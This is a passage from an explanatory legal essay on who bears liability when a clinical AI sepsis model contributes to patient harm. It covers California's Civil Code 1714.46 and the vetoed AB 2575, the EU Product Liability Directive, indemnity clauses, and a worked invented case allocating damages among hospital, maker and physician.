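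The hospital may also be at fault for how it organises the work. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that gives its physicians more patients because they only have to check the software's output. If a physician misses an error, her liability may partly shield the clinic, even though the patient load it set made careful checking impossible.

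Giorgetti and colleagues acknowledge that a court can divide liability among several parties, but they worry that the physician's share will exceed her real part in the decision. A patient's lawyer has a good reason to prevent this, since the clinic can usually pay more than the physician. The lawyer would need evidence of the workload, such as how many recommendations each physician had to review per hour.

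Hospitals are vicariously liable for the negligence of most nurses. This liability covers a smaller share of physicians, because many who treat patients at American hospitals are not hospital employees, and California restricts hospitals from employing physicians. A hospital may still be liable for an independent physician's negligence if the patient reasonably believed that the physician worked for the hospital, as someone brought into an emergency department usually would.

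If no employee was at fault, the patient must prove that the hospital itself was careless or that the maker is liable. Price and Cohen's proposal for broader hospital liability would leave the patient with less to prove, because it would matter less who employed whom.

Product claims against hospitals are less common because courts usually treat hospitals as service providers. Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024) describes an exception, in which a man whose wife died after a contaminated infusion could bring product and warranty claims against the hospital. He still had to prove a breach of the standard of care, so bringing them as product claims did not make his case easier to prove.

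### Superseding cause in California

A careless maker or hospital may avoid liability if a later event, called a superseding cause, broke the legal link between its carelessness and the harm. Someone else's ordinary carelessness usually isn't enough if the defendant should have foreseen it. If a hospital turns off an alert by mistake and a busy nurse then fails to notice that a patient is deteriorating, the hospital should have foreseen her failure, because the alert existed to prevent it. If a visitor deliberately disconnects the patient's oxygen, the hospital has a much better argument that the visitor's act was a superseding cause.

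Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A hospital therefore can't defend itself by claiming that its sepsis model made the decision alone. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

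Legislators passed the section as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), concedes that no defendant is known to have used the defence successfully. It cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

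TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of AB 316 but feared that it would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation or someone else's fault. The committee thought the text already allowed such evidence. Senators nevertheless amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allowed (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). The clarification was worthwhile because a patient's own lawyer may need to show how a model worked.

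Section 1714.46 stops a defendant from blaming the software but does not stop a maker from blaming the clinician who trusted it. AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have added section 1714.48 to address that argument. Under the final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, a defendant who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision-support system could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override its output was a superseding cause.

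The clause would have covered only cases in which a clinician accepted an output and the patient sued over harm from the system. It would have helped a patient whose nurse failed to override a wrong "low risk" score, but not one whose nurse dismissed a correct alert. In the second case, the hospital could still have argued that the dismissal broke the causal link to the patient's harm, even if the hospital had swamped the nurse with false alarms.

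It also left defendants with several arguments.

| What a maker or hospital might argue | Would AB 2575 have allowed it? |
|---|---|
| The physician's failure to override ends our liability | No |
| The physician was mostly at fault and should pay most of the loss | Yes |
| The patient would have died anyway | Yes |
| We could not have foreseen this harm | Yes |
| We gave the hospital clear warnings about the system's limits | Yes |

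A physician's failure is a superseding cause largely because nobody could have foreseen it. A maker might therefore have used its right to argue about foreseeability to make much the same argument as the forbidden one in different words, and a judge would have had to decide whether the bill allowed it.

The provision on warnings, which legislators added after June, covers disclosures and disclaimers given to the hospital, clinic or physician's office, even if the nurse using the system never saw them. A jury could have given a warning little weight if the hospital had never passed it on, but the maker would have been entitled to rely on it.

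Another late addition exempted malpractice suits against licensed people who provide direct care. A physician who had modified a model herself could therefore still have argued that a nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause. The exemption did not extend to the hospital as an organisation. The bill applied only to AI, as redefined during the session, so it probably would not have covered a drug-interaction checker that applies a fixed list.

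Supporters of the bill wanted to stop companies from shifting blame to clinicians. National Nurses United said the bill would ensure that developers and deployers "cannot easily evade accountability". The argument is strongest against a maker that advertises human review as a safety feature, because that maker expects clinicians to catch some errors and knows they will miss others. It should not escape liability for its own carelessness by treating a predictable miss as an extraordinary event.

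*AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a June letter from the California Hospital Association opposing the bill, warned of "perverse liability incentives." Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health and Stanford Health Care also signed it. But most of the letter concerns the bill's rules on retaliation and disclosure, not this clause.

A better objection is that a maker only slightly at fault could owe far more than its share of the damages. In California, each defendant generally owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, but a patient can collect all economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, from any liable defendant. A maker found 1% at fault might have to pay for years of nursing care if the physician's insurance ran out. Under the bill, the maker could not have avoided liability by arguing that a physician ignored an obvious error.

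That outcome can be unfair, but the alternative can be worse for the patient, who would go uncompensated even though a company had contributed to his injury. California law also divides economic losses this way in general, including when the defendant is a careless builder or driver. Legislators who think this is unfair to makers should change the rule for collecting damages instead of preserving a defence that removes the maker's liability altogether.

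The clause might have changed few final verdicts, because courts should already reject the defence when the clinician's failure was foreseeable. It would have mattered more before trial, because a maker that can argue it has no liability has less reason to settle, and the patient may run out of money before a judge rejects the argument. Holland & Knight call the defence a key way for AI vendors to shift liability to clinicians. Neither of the reasons they report for Newsom's veto concerned this clause, so the legislature could pass it separately.

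### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or the maker's. A patient injured by a defective sepsis model will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but will still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

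The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must pass laws to implement it by the same date. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because an EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. The United Kingdom's 1987 Act is based on that directive, and it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own.

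The maker of a clinical AI system remains responsible for what it still controls after the sale. Under ordinary product rules, a maker can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from an update the maker supplied, or from its failure to supply one needed for safety. But the maker may have a defence if the hospital refuses to install a safety update, because that failure is outside the maker's control.

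A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the maker's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law decides what counts as substantial, so the regulatory test for taking on a maker's duties also affects who pays. Retraining a model might qualify if the hospital then uses it for its patients. The hospital can avoid product liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

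The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. This may greatly help patients who could not afford to have an expert reconstruct the model.

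A maker must also pay the patient in full even if a third party contributed to the harm. It can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital or physician under national law. This protects European patients more than AB 2575 would have protected Californians, since the bill would have let a maker ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the physician.

But the directive covers only defective products. A patient who claims that a hospital set a reckless threshold on a sound model must rely on national negligence law and usually has to prove fault. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove when they involved AI.

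### What contracts can change

Makers and hospitals often decide in advance who will bear a loss. With an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses. A liability cap limits what one party can claim from the other, often to a multiple of the fees paid. A configuration clause makes the hospital responsible for the settings it chooses.

These terms bind only the maker and the hospital, so an injured patient can still sue the maker even if the hospital has agreed to indemnify it. The maker can then seek reimbursement from the hospital, but it bears the loss if the hospital can't pay. The EU directive expressly prevents a maker from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

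An indemnity can be efficient when the party giving it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For example, a hospital that insists on an unusual threshold should pay if someone is injured as a result. But the indemnity is harmful if it also covers the maker's updates. Suppose testing an update and notifying the hospital would cost the maker $5,000, and doing neither creates a 5% chance of an injury for which the maker would owe $300,000. The expected cost of doing neither is $15,000, so the maker should spend the $5,000. If the hospital has promised to pay the $300,000, the maker saves $5,000 by doing neither.

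A sensible configuration clause would make the hospital liable for settings it chose outside a tested range, and the maker liable for its model, defaults and updates. Both would need to keep dated records, or they will argue about which change caused the problem. The documents that SB 503 requires from makers will help Californian hospitals show what the maker recommended.

Small hospitals that can't negotiate such terms should at least ask their insurers to read the contract before they sign it, since some liability policies do not cover losses that the policyholder has agreed to bear for another company. Otherwise, a hospital could agree to indemnify the maker for its mistakes and discover only after an injury that its insurance doesn't cover them.

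### An invented case

A hospital raises the threshold on its sepsis model from 60 to 65 after nurses complain about false alarms, but does not test the change. A month later, the maker releases an update without notice that lowers some patients' scores by five points. A man with an infection who would have scored 68 before the update scores 63, and the screen labels him low risk. An independent physician accepts the result without examining him properly and sends him home. The man develops severe sepsis, and his damages for lost income, medical costs and pain total $1,000,000.

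Both changes were necessary for the error. The patient's old score of 68 would still have triggered an alert at the new threshold, and his new score of 63 would have triggered one at the old threshold. The physician could still have prevented the harm by examining him. A jury finds the hospital 50% at fault, the maker 30% and the physician 20%.

The table assumes that the patient was not at fault, that no legal cap reduces his damages, that each party owes only its own share, and that everyone can pay. It also assumes that any indemnity is valid and unlimited.

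| Situation | Hospital pays | Maker pays | Physician pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent physician; each pays its share | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Independent physician; hospital indemnifies maker | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Independent physician; her failure is a superseding cause | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Employed physician; each pays its share | $700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Employed physician; hospital indemnifies maker | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
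| Employed physician; her failure is a superseding cause | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

The superseding-cause defence makes the physician's liability five times as large, although the jury thought her the least to blame. If the hospital employs her, only the maker benefits from the defence, because the hospital would no longer be liable for its own carelessness over the threshold but would have to pay for her negligence instead. Hospitals that employ their physicians therefore had a financial reason to support this part of AB 2575.

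If AB 2575 had become law, the maker and the hospital could not have used the superseding-cause defence, but they could have argued to the jury that the physician deserved more than 20% of the blame. If the jury had put her share at 60% and divided the rest in the same proportion as before, she would have owed $600,000, the hospital $250,000 and the maker $150,000. She would still have owed less than if the defence had succeeded.

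The result also changes if the physician has no insurance and no money. If each party owes only its own share, the patient loses the physician's $200,000. If California's rule applies and $600,000 of the loss is economic, the patient can collect all of that from the hospital and the maker, but only their 80% of the remaining $400,000, or $320,000. He receives $920,000 in total. If the hospital and the maker divide the physician's share of the economic loss in proportion to their fault, the hospital pays $575,000 and the maker $345,000.

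A small change in the facts would make causation harder to prove. If the man would have scored 62 before the update, either the new threshold or the update alone would have silenced the alert. The hospital could then argue that the update would have caused the miss anyway, and the maker could say the same of the threshold. Courts generally reject both arguments and treat each change as a cause if either alone would have been enough. The patient would still need records of both changes to show what had happened.

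In the European Union, the patient could claim the whole $1,000,000 from the maker if he proved that the update made the model defective and helped cause his injury. The maker would have to pay him in full and then seek $500,000 from the hospital and $200,000 from the physician, if national law divided the loss by fault. The maker would also bear the risk that either could not pay.
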